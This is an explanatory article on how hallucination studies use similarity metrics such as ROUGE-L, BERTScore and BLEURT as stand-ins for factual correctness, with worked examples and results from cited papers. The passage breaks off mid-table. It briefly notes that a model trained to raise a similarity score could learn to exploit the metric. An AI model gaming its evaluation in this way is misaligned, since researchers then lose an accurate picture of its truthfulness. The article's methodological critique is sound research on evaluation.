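# Similarity scores as a stand-in for factual correctness in hallucination research

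## What does a paper measure when it reports fewer hallucinations?

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, sometimes hallucinate. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines hallucination as content that reads well but is inaccurate or lacks support in external evidence. Much of the research is on detecting hallucinations after a model has produced them or on getting models to produce fewer, which is called mitigation.

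Papers in both lines of research report success as a number that summarizes thousands of decisions about whether an answer was right. Checking each answer against the facts takes time and money, so many papers use a formula to measure how closely its text matches an answer that the dataset lists as correct, and they count a close match as true. This method is quick, cheap and repeatable, but it can accept wrong answers and reject right ones.

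*The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-examination of hallucination detectors, gives the example of a dataset question about how many episodes season 14 of the television series *Grey's Anatomy* had. The reference answer stored in the dataset is "24 episodes". A model answered "23 episodes", which is fluent but wrong. If a second model had answered "There were twenty-four", it would have been correct but shared no words with the reference answer, whereas the wrong answer shares one of its two words.

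### True of the world or true to a source

The word "hallucination" can mean that an answer is factually incorrect or that it is unfaithful. An answer is factually correct if its claims are true, and faithful if a source text given to the model supports them. If the model receives a fan page that miscounts a season's episodes as 23, the answer "23 episodes" is faithful but false. Huang (2026) makes the same point in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, using a passage that names the previous holder of an office. A model that copies the name is faithful to the passage, while one that names the current holder may be correct but lacks support from the passage.

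Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, distinguished unsupported text from false text in news summaries, where there is always a source to check. Their annotators marked every stretch of a summary that the article did not support, and did not count paraphrases as hallucinations. More than 70% of the single-sentence summaries contained an unsupported stretch. Some of the added material was true, because a model can draw on background knowledge, but over 90% of the additions from outside the article were wrong. The two failures mostly occurred together in that data, which makes them easy to conflate.

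*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes hallucination from factual error and defines hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". But a trivia question comes with no source, and as models began to answer from memory, researchers extended the term to cover factual errors. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead reserves "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the model's input or its training data. Under that definition, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 does not hallucinate when it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. Its answer is out of date, because Paris has hosted the Games since. The disagreement matters in practice because a model can hallucinate less without knowing any more, by learning to decline questions it is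 uncertain about.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) argues that every definition picks a reference "world", meaning whatever counts as the truth for the task, and a rule for settling conflicts between sources. The paper asks what researchers have measured when they claim that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%". In many question-answering experiments, the reference world is only the list of answers stored in the dataset, and an answer counts as true if it is on that list. A similarity score loosens the test further by accepting answers that resemble a stored one.

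The list of reference answers can also be incomplete or wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that an answer that fails to match may be valid but missing from the dataset. Bang and colleagues found incorrect reference answers in TruthfulQA, a widely used set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

### Two experiments that need the same answer key

A mitigation method is a change to training, prompting, retrieval or decoding (the step at which a model picks its next word) meant to make a model hallucinate less. Researchers test one by asking a model the same questions with and without the method and comparing the share of correct answers. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), which tests a training method, reports a hallucination rate, which is the percentage of incorrect answers for short questions and the percentage of incorrect claims for long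 texts.

A paper that reports fewer hallucinations has labelled each answer "correct" or "hallucinated" and counted the labels. If the labelling rule marks 40 of a model's 100 answers correct before a change and 50 after it, the paper reports a gain of ten points. The count does not show whether the model made ten fewer errors or had already given those ten answers correctly, in words that the rule rejected.

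A paper that counts hallucinations also has to decide how to label refusals. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, including "I don't know". A model that guesses whenever it is unsure therefore outscores an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty, although only the guesser hallucinates. So a paper that reports higher accuracy has not necessarily shown that the model makes fewer false statements.

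Detection studies instead use the correctness label to evaluate a detector, a method that scores how likely an answer is to be a hallucination. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues have the model answer the same question ten times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and calculate how widely the answers are spread across the groups. A wide spread suggests that the model is guessing. The detector works without the reference answer, which the researchers use only afterwards to check whether the high scores went to wrong answers. A detector therefore gets credit for agreeing with the correctness label even when the label is mistaken.

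The usual measure of this agreement is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher hallucination score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect separation yields 1. For example, suppose two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct answers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a correct answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

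Now suppose the labelling rule marks the correct answer that scored 0.6 as wrong, perhaps because it is a paraphrase. The detector's scores don't change, but its AUROC rises to 1. One such error hardly matters among thousands of answers, but a rule that keeps making the same kind of error is more worrying, because the gaps between published detectors are not large. Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for their method and 0.691 for a simpler version that ignores meaning.

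### Where the labels come from

Researchers judge every other kind of label against those of human annotators. For *The Illusion of Progress*, three people independently marked each of 200 answers as correct, incorrect or a refusal. But Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in their detection study *HaloScope*, describe such labelling as labor-intensive and note that it must keep up with the changing output of new models.

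A similarity metric replaces the annotator by scoring how close an answer is to the reference answer, and a threshold turns the score into a label. ROUGE is a lexical-overlap metric, which means it only counts the words and word sequences that two texts share. BERTScore and BLEURT are learned metrics, which use trained neural networks and can give credit for different words with similar meanings. Du and colleagues count an answer as truthful when its BLEURT score exceeds 0.5. *The Illusion of Progress* applies a threshold of 0.3 to ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE that runs from 0 to 1. With that threshold, the *Grey's Anatomy* question is labelled as follows.

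| Answer | True? | ROUGE-L score against "24 episodes" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "24 episodes" | Yes | 1.0 | Correct |
| "There were twenty-four" | Yes | 0 | Hallucinated |
| "23 episodes" | No | 0.5 | Correct |

Changing the threshold would not fix this, because the false answer scores higher than the true paraphrase. Any threshold low enough to accept the paraphrase would also accept the false answer.

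An LLM judge is a language model that researchers ask to decide whether an answer is correct, usually with the reference answer in view. Farquhar and colleagues used both kinds of automatic label. They measured word overlap for answers of a few words, with a threshold of 0.5. This failed for full sentences, because a long answer overlaps too little with a short reference, so they asked GPT-4 whether the two meant the same thing. If the correct answer is 24 episodes, a competent judge should accept "There were twenty-four" and reject "23 episodes", but judges do make errors. Any mistake in the reference answer also carries over to a judge that relies on it.

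Researchers test how good an automatic label is by comparing it with human labels. Suppose annotators find 60 of 100 answers correct and 40 wrong, and a metric accepts 45 of the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones. Its true-acceptance rate, also called recall, is the share of correct answers it accepts, which is 45 out of 60, or 75%. Its false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, which is 10 out of 40, or 25%. Its precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, which is 45 out of 55, or 82%.

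Hallucination papers often treat "hallucinated" as the class to find instead. The same metric rejects 45 answers, of which 30 are wrong, so its precision for this class is 67%. It catches 30 of the 40 wrong answers, so its recall is 75%. Readers need to check which class a paper uses before comparing its precision and recall with another paper's.

Cohen's kappa measures how much two sets of labels agree beyond chance. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In the example, the metric and the annotators agree on 75 of the 100 answers. Two labellers assigning labels at random in the same proportions would agree on about 51. Kappa divides the surplus of 24 by the largest possible surplus, 49, which gives 0.49. *The Illusion of Progress* reports a kappa of 0.799 among its annotators.

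### When only the metric changes

Some papers label the same task in several ways. *Shaking to Reveal* (2025), a detection study, reports results with an LLM judge, BLEURT and ROUGE-L. Such comparisons can expose a flip, a conclusion that changes when the metric changes but the questions, models and answers stay the same. Flips come in four grades: the order of two methods reverses, the winner changes, a difference gains or loses statistical significance, or only the size of a difference changes.

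*The Illusion of Progress* tested two models on three datasets, once with five worked examples in the prompt and once without. The examples raised accuracy in all six combinations of model and dataset when ROUGE was used to score the answers, but in only one when an LLM judge was used. For Llama on NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, accuracy rose from 24.2% to 28.1% under ROUGE but fell from 43.2% to 29.2% under the judge. One likely reason is that the examples taught the models to phrase answers like those in the dataset.

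Most of the fall under the judge comes from refusals, which the study counts as hallucinations. Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 questions with the examples and 139 without them. Excluding refusals, false answers make up about 52% of the total with the examples and 53% without them. ROUGE shows a gain and the judge shows a large loss, although the rate of false statements barely changed.

Switching from ROUGE to the judge can change which method a study reports as best. Among six detectors tested on Llama's answers to NQ-Open with no examples in the prompt, eRank had the highest AUROC under ROUGE, at 0.825. It measures how varied a model's internal representations are. Under the judge, eRank fell to fourth place with 0.632, and the semantic entropy method of Farquhar and colleagues came first with 0.742.

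The choice of metric can also determine whether a result is statistically significant. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, tested whether instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, affects hallucination scores. One of their datasets, FaithDial, tests faithfulness by requiring a model to base its side of a conversation on a supplied text. Under SacreBLEU, a lexical-overlap metric, the p-value on FaithDial was 0.246, which means that if tuning had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur about a quarter of the time. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05. With GPT-4 as the judge, the p-value rounded to zero.

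In the mildest cases, both metrics show that a method helps, but the size of the improvement differs. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that worked examples raised the accuracy of the model Mistral on the trivia dataset TriviaQA by 24.8 points under ROUGE (from 29.0% to 53.8%) and by 4.9 points under the judge (from 64.8% to 69.7%). A paper that counted every rejected answer as a hallucination could report 35% fewer hallucinations using ROUGE and 14% fewer using the judge.

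## How do ROUGE, BERTScore and BLEURT compute a score, and why can a false answer score well?

ROUGE-L, BERTScore and BLEURT each compare a model's answer with a reference answer and return one number. They don't use the question or check the answer against any other source. ROUGE-L counts identical words, BERTScore compares words by the contexts they occur in, and BLEURT predicts how a person would rate one text as a rendering of the other.

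### ROUGE-L: shared words in the same order

Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE in 2004 as a package for evaluating summaries. One version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest common subsequence of two texts, which is the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, even if other words come in between. For "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", the longest common subsequence is "flights from New York".

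Let L be the number of words in that series, n the number of words in the answer and r the number of words in the reference. Precision is L/n, the share of the answer's words that belong to the match. Recall is L/r, the share of the reference's words that belong to it. (Both terms count words here, whereas for correctness labels they count answers.) The usual form of the score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

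F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2L / (n + r)

The table applies the formula to three answers, with a threshold of 0.3. The calculation splits text at spaces, so "9/11" and "Al-Qaeda" each count as one word, and it ignores capitalization.

| Answer | Reference | True? | L | n | r | F1 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is Paris" | "Paris" | Yes | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.286 | Hallucinated |
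| "The US government caused 9/11" | "Al-Qaeda caused the 9/11 attacks" | No | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0.40 | Correct |
| "Osama bin Laden's network did it" | "Al-Qaeda caused the 9/11 attacks" | Yes | 0 | 6 | 5 | 0 | Hallucinated |

The false answer in the second row is from GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, in reply to the TruthfulQA question "Who really caused 9/11?" The words it shares with the reference, "caused" and "9/11", both come from the question. Wrong answers often repeat part of the question, and so do reference answers written as full sentences. Here, the matching words have no bearing on who was responsible.

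*Uncertainty in Language Models* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the usual choice of threshold ad hoc. As with the *Grey's Anatomy* answers, no threshold would label these three correctly.

The score also depends on how a program splits text into words. Some programs split at punctuation as well as spaces, which turns "9/11" and "Al-Qaeda" into two words each. The false answer then has six words, the reference has seven, and they share three ("caused", "9" and "11"), so F1 rises from 0.40 to 0.46. With a threshold of 0.45, the label would depend on the program.

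A false answer can score higher when the reference is longer. If an answer copies an r-word reference but gets one word wrong, L is r − 1 and F1 is (r − 1)/r, which is 0.5 for a two-word reference, 0.8 for a five-word reference and 0.95 for a twenty-word reference. The wrong word could be the name or date that the question asked for, but it counts no more than any other word. Removing a negation can also leave the score high. Against the reference "Vaccines do not cause autism", the answer "Vaccines cause autism" has an F1 of 0.75, because all three of its words appear in the reference in the same order.

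### How extra words lower the score of a correct answer

The Paris answer fails for a different reason. It contains the whole reference, but it also contains five other words. When an answer of n words contains all r words of the reference in order, L equals r. Recall is then 1, precision is r/n, and the score depends only on the two lengths:

F1 = 2r / (n + r)

The score falls below a threshold t when n is greater than r(2 − t)/t. The limit is about 5.7 times the length of the reference for a threshold of 0.3, and three times for a threshold of 0.5. The next table shows the longest answer that still reaches each threshold, assuming the answer contains the whole reference.

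| Words in the reference | Longest answer scoring at least 0.3 | Longest answer scoring at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 words | 3 words |
| 2 | 11 words | 6 words |
| 5 | 28 words | 15 words |
| 10 | 56 words | 30 words |

Differences in length limit scores most on trivia questions, because the reference is often a single name or number while chatbots tend to answer in sentences. "There were 24 episodes in season 14 of *Grey's Anatomy*" is correct and contains the reference "24 episodes", but it scores only 0.33 because it is ten words long, while the false answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5.

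The formula uses only word counts, so the score doesn't depend on whether the extra words are true. "The capital of Spain is Paris" gets the same score against the reference answer "Paris" as "The capital of France is Paris" does. A method that only shortens a model's answers can therefore raise ROUGE-L without changing what they claim. How much this length bias distorts real experiments has to be measured, since it depends on how much answer lengths vary between the methods being compared.

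Using recall alone would remove the length effect, because every answer that contains the reference would score 1. But "It is Lyon, not Paris" would also score 1, and so would a list of fifty cities that included Paris. Precision is meant to stop a long text from scoring well just by containing everything.

### BERTScore: words compared through vectors

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed BERTScore to fix the failure on paraphrases. They compare two candidates with the reference "people like foreign cars". "Consumers prefer imported cars" means the same thing, while "people like visiting places abroad" does not. Two older metrics, BLEU, a lexical-overlap metric from machine translation, and METEOR, which also matches word stems and synonyms, both give the wrong candidate a higher score. ROUGE-L does too, with an F1 of 0.25 for the paraphrase and 0.44 for the other sentence.

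BERTScore matches similar words as well as identical ones. A neural network such as BERT first splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector, called a contextual embedding, depends on the surrounding words, so "bank" has a different vector in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans. The network learned to produce these vectors mostly by predicting missing words in large amounts of text. For English, Zhang and colleagues recommend a 24-layer version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT.

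The next step is to compute the cosine similarity of every token in the answer with every token in the reference. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. BERTScore then pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text. This matching is "greedy", since several tokens can share the same partner. Recall is the average of the best similarities for the reference's tokens, precision is the same average for the answer's tokens, and F1 combines them as before:

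Recall = (1/r) × the sum, over reference tokens, of each token's highest similarity to any answer token

Precision = (1/n) × the sum, over answer tokens, of each token's highest similarity to any reference token

Suppose the reference is "24 episodes" and the answer is "23 episodes". The two copies of "episodes" might have a similarity of 0.98, slightly below 1 because their contexts differ, and "23" and "24" might have a similarity of 0.90. Precision, recall and F1 would then all be 0.94. These figures are invented, but we can expect "23" and "24" to have a high similarity because a network that learns by filling gaps in text tends to give similar vectors to words that fit the same gaps, and these two fit almost all the same ones. The same is true of two capital cities, or of "rose" and "fell" in a sentence about prices.

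BERTScore has an optional setting that gives rare words more weight. A word's weight is the negative natural logarithm of the share of reference sentences that contain it (its inverse document frequency). If "episodes" occurs in half of the references and "24" in one out of a hundred, their weights are 0.69 and 4.61, and recall in the example falls from 0.94 to 0.91. It cannot fall below 0.90, however large the weight on the number, because a weighted average is never lower than its lowest term. The weights can only help if the network gives the right word and the wrong word clearly different vectors. Zhang and colleagues found that the setting helped with image captions but made little difference for translations, and they left it off for most of their experiments.

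The last step, rescaling, is also optional. Raw BERTScores occupy only a narrow part of the possible range, so even unrelated sentences can score high. Zhang and colleagues therefore computed the average score b of a million random sentence pairs and rescaled each score to (score − b)/(1 − b). An unrelated pair then scores about 0. If b were 0.8, the raw score of 0.94 would become 0.70.

Rescaling does not affect the order of the answers, but it can greatly change which ones a fixed threshold labels as correct. With b at 0.8, a threshold of 0.5 on the raw scores would accept the typical pair of unrelated sentences, while the same threshold on rescaled scores corresponds to a raw score of 0.9. If a paper reports a BERTScore threshold without saying whether it rescaled the scores, readers can't tell what it counted as correct.

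Zhang and colleagues also tested whether BERTScore can detect a change of meaning when the words stay the same. They used pairs of questions from the website Quora, some of which were paraphrases, and 667 harder pairs in which word swaps often changed the meaning, as with the flights between New York and Florida. They evaluated each metric by its AUROC, here the chance that a paraphrase scores higher than a pair with different meanings. ROUGE-L fell from 0.740 on the ordinary pairs to 0.536 on the harder ones, close to guessing. BERTScore fell from 0.761 to 0.685.

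BERTScore is clearly better than ROUGE-L on this test, although its 0.685 still means that a pair with different meanings outscores a paraphrase almost a third of the time. Part of the shortfall seems to come from the averaging rather than from the network. A BERT classifier reached 0.831 on the swaps after training on similar examples. Without them it scored 0.351, which is worse than guessing, so it had learned to treat shared words as a sign of shared meaning.

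### BLEURT: a prediction of human ratings

BERTScore applies a fixed formula to the vectors. *BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) instead trains a network to produce the score. BERT reads the reference and the candidate text together and returns one vector for the pair, which a final layer converts into a single number. That number is meant to predict how a human would rate the candidate, given the reference.

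Human ratings are scarce, so Sellam and colleagues first trained the network on artificial data. They took 1.8 million passages from Wikipedia and made about 6.5 million altered versions in three ways:

- They blanked out words and had BERT fill the gaps, which gives fluent text with different words in it.
- They translated passages into another language and back, which mostly gives paraphrases, along with some translation errors.
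- They deleted random words from about 30% of the results, to prepare the metric for incomplete output.

The network learned to predict nine signals that a computer could calculate for each of these pairs, with no human ratings. Three were the pair's BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore values. Four estimated how likely one text was to turn into the other when translated into French or German and back. One indicated whether an alteration came from translation or from gap-filling. The last came from an entailment classifier, a model that estimates whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

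The entailment signal comes closest to checking a claim. Suppose gap-filling changes "founded in 1979" to "founded in 1997". A good entailment classifier would mark a contradiction, but the pair's ROUGE and BERTScore values would be high, and BLEURT learned from all three signals. Sellam and colleagues chose the signals' weights by testing which mixture agreed best with human ratings of translations. When they retrained the network with individual signals removed, they found that entailment, BERTScore and translation likelihood improved its agreement with human raters, while BLEU and ROUGE reduced it. They kept BLEU and ROUGE anyway, in case these helped with other tasks.

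In the final stage, fine-tuning, the network learned to predict human ratings of translations into English, mostly of news. The ratings came from WMT, an annual machine translation competition, with between 5,360 and 147,691 rated examples depending on the year. Training minimized the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings.

Raters judge translations by degree, so a rater may reasonably give a middling or even a good score to a long, fluent sentence with one wrong date. The same sentence is false as an answer to a question about the date, but a network that imitates the raters perfectly would still give it the same score.

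BLEURT scores have no specified range, as Karpinska, Raj and colleagues note in *DEMETR* (2022), a diagnostic study of translation metrics. Du and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5 in *HaloScope*, but nothing in BLEURT's training makes 0.5 the midpoint between false and true.

Sellam and colleagues also trained BLEURT on poorly rated translations and tested it on highly rated ones. The more they widened this gap in quality, the less BLEURT agreed with human raters, although the artificial training data made it much more robust. At the widest gap, it did worse than the older metrics. They cite the common explanation that good texts are harder to rank against each other than against bad ones. This is a reason to be cautious about applying BLEURT to recent language models, whose false answers are often as fluent as their correct ones.

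### What one wrong detail costs

A direct way to test a metric is to damage a good text in a known way and see how much the score falls. Karpinska and colleagues did this with machine translations into English from ten languages, using 100 sentences per language, each 15 to 25 words long. They started with translations of acceptable quality and made versions with exactly one error each. People checked all of the roughly 31,000 examples, which covered 35 types of alteration.

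The critical errors included antonyms, negations, wrong names and wrong numbers. "Relieve the pain" became "relieve the pleasure", a committee's recommendation of a resignation was changed to "didn't recommend", the television host Stephen Colbert became John Oliver, and the year a consulate opened changed from 1979 to 1997. The researchers kept the changes plausible, for example by choosing months between 1 and 12. Major errors lost some detail, such as "church" becoming "building", and minor errors, such as a missing full stop, left the meaning easy to recover.

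For each pair, a metric passed if it scored the original higher than the damaged version. A tie counted as a failure. The table shows the percentage of pairs each metric passed. ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and BLEURT-20 is a later version of BLEURT.

| Metric | Critical errors | Major errors | Minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 80.29% | 83.43% | 72.49% |
| ROUGE-2 | 76.91% | 80.99% | 47.10% |
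| BERTScore | 98.11% | 96.22% | 98.50% |
| BLEURT-20 | 98.78% | 95.63% | 97.98% |

The lexical-overlap metrics can miss an error when the translation and the reference already use different words. If the reference has "proposed" where the translation has "recommended", changing "recommended" to "rejected" removes no match, and the score may stay the same. The learned metrics almost always give a lower score when an error is introduced.

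These results are impressive, but the task was easier than labelling correctness. The metric only had to score a damaged sentence lower than the original, by any amount. A correctness label depends on comparing a single score with a threshold, so how far the score drops matters too.

Karpinska and colleagues measured the effect of each change to a translation by dividing the drop in score it caused by the drop from replacing the whole translation with an empty string. For BERTScore, this ratio was 0.044 for a wrong number, 0.067 for a wrong gender pronoun, and 0.33 for putting the whole sentence in lower case, which doesn't change its meaning. If a good translation scored 0.90 and an empty string scored 0, the version with the wrong number would score about 0.86 and the lower-case version about 0.60. A threshold of 0.7 would then reject the lower-case version even though it is correct, while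 accepting the one with the wrong number.

Learned metrics in general have this problem. A wrong number lowered the score by at most 0.07, and a plausible extra word that changed the meaning lowered it by 0.032 to 0.12. Repeating the last word of the sentence four times, which is ugly but harmless, lowered it by 0.086 to 0.72. Karpinska and colleagues also cite *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, a 2021 study by Michael Hanna and Ondřej Bojar, which found that BERTScore is better at detecting errors in major content words than at detecting small ones.

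Sentence length probably explains much of this. BERTScore averages over tokens, so one wrong token among twenty has little effect on the score. A wrong token has much more effect in a two-word answer, so the figures from *DEMETR* are a better guide to sentence-length answers than to short trivia answers. Long answers to short references pose a different problem, because precision then averages over many tokens that have no counterpart in the reference.

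A second set of tests comes from He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*. Earlier research had found that networks like BERT can be insensitive to negation and to changes of name, so He and colleagues tested whether metrics that rely on such networks have the same weakness. They damaged human-written summaries and translations in 18 ways, in increasing amounts. Among other changes, they negated sentences and swapped names between sentences, so that a woman who visited an office in Boston and talked about Paris now visited one in Paris and talked about Boston. A metric passed if its average score kept falling as the damage increased.

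Most metrics passed most of the tests, and He and colleagues list neither negation nor swapped names among BERTScore's failures. They tested BLEURT only on translations, where they did not swap names, so their results don't show how it responds to swapped names. A metric again passed if its average score over a whole dataset fell by any amount. The tests therefore support *DEMETR*'s finding that the scores move in the right direction, but they don't show that the scores move far enough for a threshold to catch a false answer.

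BERTScore and ROUGE failed when He and colleagues cut off the ends of summaries. Recall fell, as it should, because content was missing. But precision rose, apparently because different summaries of the same article are more alike at the beginning than at the end, and the two changes cancelled out in F1, which combines precision and recall. An answer that opens like the reference but leaves out a necessary qualification could benefit in the same way. All metrics passed this test on single-sentence translations, where the two human versions differed by only a few words and the loss was easier to detect.

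He and colleagues also ran a program that searched for harmful changes that BERTScore would not penalize. It altered a translation one token at a time, always choosing the change that gave the highest score. In one case it replaced "seven coworkers" with "eight coworkers", which raised the BERTScore by 0.28%. Numbers, pronouns and articles were common targets. When the researchers turned such changes into general rules and applied them to the whole dataset, the changes did not reliably escape a penalty, so the coworkers example is not the normal outcome for a changed number.

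Mu (2022), in *Similarity between Units of Natural Language*, deliberately attacked similarity metrics with systems that produced strings that were not summaries at all. Some of these strings scored higher than the output of leading summarization systems. Ordinary language models don't write such strings, so the attacks are more relevant when developers train a model to raise a similarity score, because the model could learn to exploit the metric.

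### The work these metrics were meant for

Researchers designed ROUGE, BERTScore and BLEURT to rate texts such as translations, summaries and captions, so it would be unfair to blame the metrics for failing to detect false answers. A similarity score suits their original purpose because every candidate is an attempt to convey the same content as the reference. Some candidates do this better than others, so a continuous score is more useful than a verdict of true or false. Developers mostly want to know which of two systems is better on average over thousands of sentences, and many scoring errors on individual sentences cancel out in the average.

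The learned metrics agreed with human raters more closely than BLEU did on translations from the 2017 WMT competition. Sellam and colleagues measured this agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when a metric and the raters order the sentences identically and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated. BLEURT reached 0.625, BERTScore 0.580 and a sentence-level version of BLEU 0.324.

Results from the 2018 competition show that averaging over many sentences helps. For German-to-English translation, Zhang and colleagues report correlations with human judgments of entire systems of 0.971 for BLEU and 0.999 for BERTScore. For individual sentences, the correlations were 0.415 and 0.550. The system-level and sentence-level figures use different correlation coefficients, so the size of the gap means little, but scoring single sentences is clearly harder. Correctness labels require this harder kind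 of scoring, because researchers label each answer before taking any average.

Success on one task doesn't guarantee success on another either. Zhang and colleagues recommend the F1 version of BERTScore for translation. When they used it to rank twelve image-captioning systems, its correlation with human judgments was 0.322, compared with 0.888 for the recall version and 0.090 for ROUGE-L. Since the version that works can change between translation and captioning, good results on translation are little evidence of how well a metric will label answers to factual questions.

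### Correct answers that the references leave out

Some errors would remain even if a metric judged similarity of meaning perfectly. Many questions have more than one correct answer, and a dataset lists only some of them. If the question asks for a novel by Jane Austen and the only reference is *Emma*, then *Persuasion* is correct but does not mean the same thing as the reference. ROUGE-L gives *Persuasion* a score of 0. A learned metric might score it fairly high because the two titles occur in similar contexts, but for the same reason it might also give a high score to *Jane Eyre*, which is wrong because Charlotte Brontë wrote it.

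When a dataset lists several references, both Zhang and colleagues and Sellam and colleagues use an answer's highest score against any of them. Adding a reference can therefore raise an answer's score but never lower it. This helps correct answers that resemble the new reference, but it can also raise the scores of false answers that resemble it. It doesn't help a correct answer that resembles none of the references.

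These metrics take only the answer and the reference as input, not the question, so they can give a true answer and a false one the same score. Suppose one question asks how many players a cricket team fields and another asks for any prime number above 10, both with the reference "11". If a model answers "13" to both, only the second answer is true, but the metric has to return the same score because its inputs are identical. No threshold can label both answers correctly, and training the metric further would not help, because the two cases differ only in the question.

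## How did similarity scores become labels for truth, and who still uses them?

Two lines of research turned similarity scores into correctness labels. One began in 2021 with the TruthfulQA dataset, and the other in 2023 with a paper on uncertainty in language models. Both teams compared their scoring rules with human judgments. Later papers reused the metrics but did not always keep the rule, the threshold or the kind of answer that those teams had checked.

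### TruthfulQA's true and false references

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions for *TruthfulQA* and gave each one a set of true reference answers and a set of false ones that reflect common misconceptions. They graded about 15,500 model answers by hand for their main results.

They also tested whether an automatic score could replace this grading. They used either BLEURT or ROUGE-1, a version of ROUGE that counts shared words in any order. For each answer, they found the most similar true reference and the most similar false one, and subtracted:

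Truthfulness score = similarity to the closest true reference − similarity to the closest false reference

A positive score means that the answer is closer to a true reference than to any of the false ones. The subtraction cancels much of what true and false answers have in common, such as words repeated from the question. It also reduces length bias. Suppose an answer has n words, and the closest true and false references both have r words. If the answer shares T words with the true reference and F words with the false one, the score under ROUGE-1 is:

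2T / (n + r) − 2F / (n + r) = 2(T − F) / (n + r)

Extra words that match neither reference bring this score closer to zero, but they can't change its sign.

The rule still fails when a false answer resembles none of the listed falsehoods. Lin and colleagues never treated it as the standard of truth. They trained a language model as a judge, and it matched the human grades more often than the rule did, but they recommended human grading over both.

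### HaloScope's single threshold

Du and colleagues cite TruthfulQA for their use of BLEURT in *HaloScope*, but their rule is different. They apply a threshold of 0.5 to an answer's similarity to "the ground truth" and ignore the false references.

An example shows what this loses. One TruthfulQA question is "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?", and one of its true references is "Nothing in particular happens if you crack your knuckles a lot". GPT-3 gave the first answer in the table below. The other two answers and the false reference, "You may develop arthritis if you crack your knuckles a lot", were made up for this example. The similarities are ROUGE-1 scores.

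| Answer | True? | Similarity to true reference | Similarity to false reference | Difference | Label with a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "If you crack your knuckles a lot, you may develop arthritis" | No | 0.64 | 1.00 | −0.36 | Truthful |
| "Nothing bad happens" | Yes | 0.29 | 0 | +0.29 | Hallucinated |
| "If you crack your knuckles a lot, you will not develop arthritis" | Yes | 0.61 | 0.87 | −0.26 | Truthful |

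GPT-3's answer passes the threshold because it shares seven words with the true reference, all of them from the question. The difference rule correctly rejects it because all eleven of its words also appear in the false reference. The rule also correctly accepts the second answer, which the threshold rejects. But it gets the third answer wrong, because a denial repeats most of the words of the claim it denies. False references therefore add useful information but don't make the rule reliable.

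In an appendix, Du and colleagues repeat part of their experiment with ROUGE-L and the same threshold. Against the true reference, these three answers get the same scores from ROUGE-L as from ROUGE-1, so their labels would be the same. BLEURT would give different scores, but comparing an answer only with the true reference can't show that it matches a known falsehood more closely.

TruthfulQA applies a threshold of 0.5 to truth scores from human graders, not to BLEURT scores. The graders scored each answer from 0 to 1. Lin and colleagues interpret this score as the probability that the answer is true, and use the threshold to calculate the percentage of true answers. A probability above 0.5 means that an answer is more likely true than false, which is not what a BLEURT score above 0.5 means.

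The definition of "truthful" also changed. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" qualifies. Under a similarity threshold, "No comment" counts as truthful only if it is similar enough to a stored reference.

The original difference rule would have worked for only one of the four datasets in *HaloScope*, because the other three (TriviaQA, CoQA and TyDi QA) include correct answers but no false ones. A similarity threshold works for all four.

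The labels can also affect the detector itself. HaloScope looks for signs of hallucination in a model's internal representations, and its main training step needs no labels. But Du and colleagues choose some of its settings, such as which layer of the model to read, by comparing detection performance on 100 validation questions, which requires correctness labels. If those labels come from the same similarity rule, the rule's errors influence both which version of the detector is used in the final test and the score it gets.

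### ROUGE-L in uncertainty research

The other line of research began with *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), which introduced semantic entropy, the detection method that Farquhar and colleagues developed further in 2024. To test the method, Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score against the reference exceeded 0.3.

Kuhn and colleagues checked the rule by hand on 200 answers, found close agreement, and repeated their evaluation with other rules. The next table shows some of the results. The last column is for a simpler detector, length-normalized entropy, which measures uncertainty over wordings rather than meanings.

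| Dataset | Rule for a correct answer | Answers counted as correct | AUROC of semantic entropy | AUROC of simpler entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
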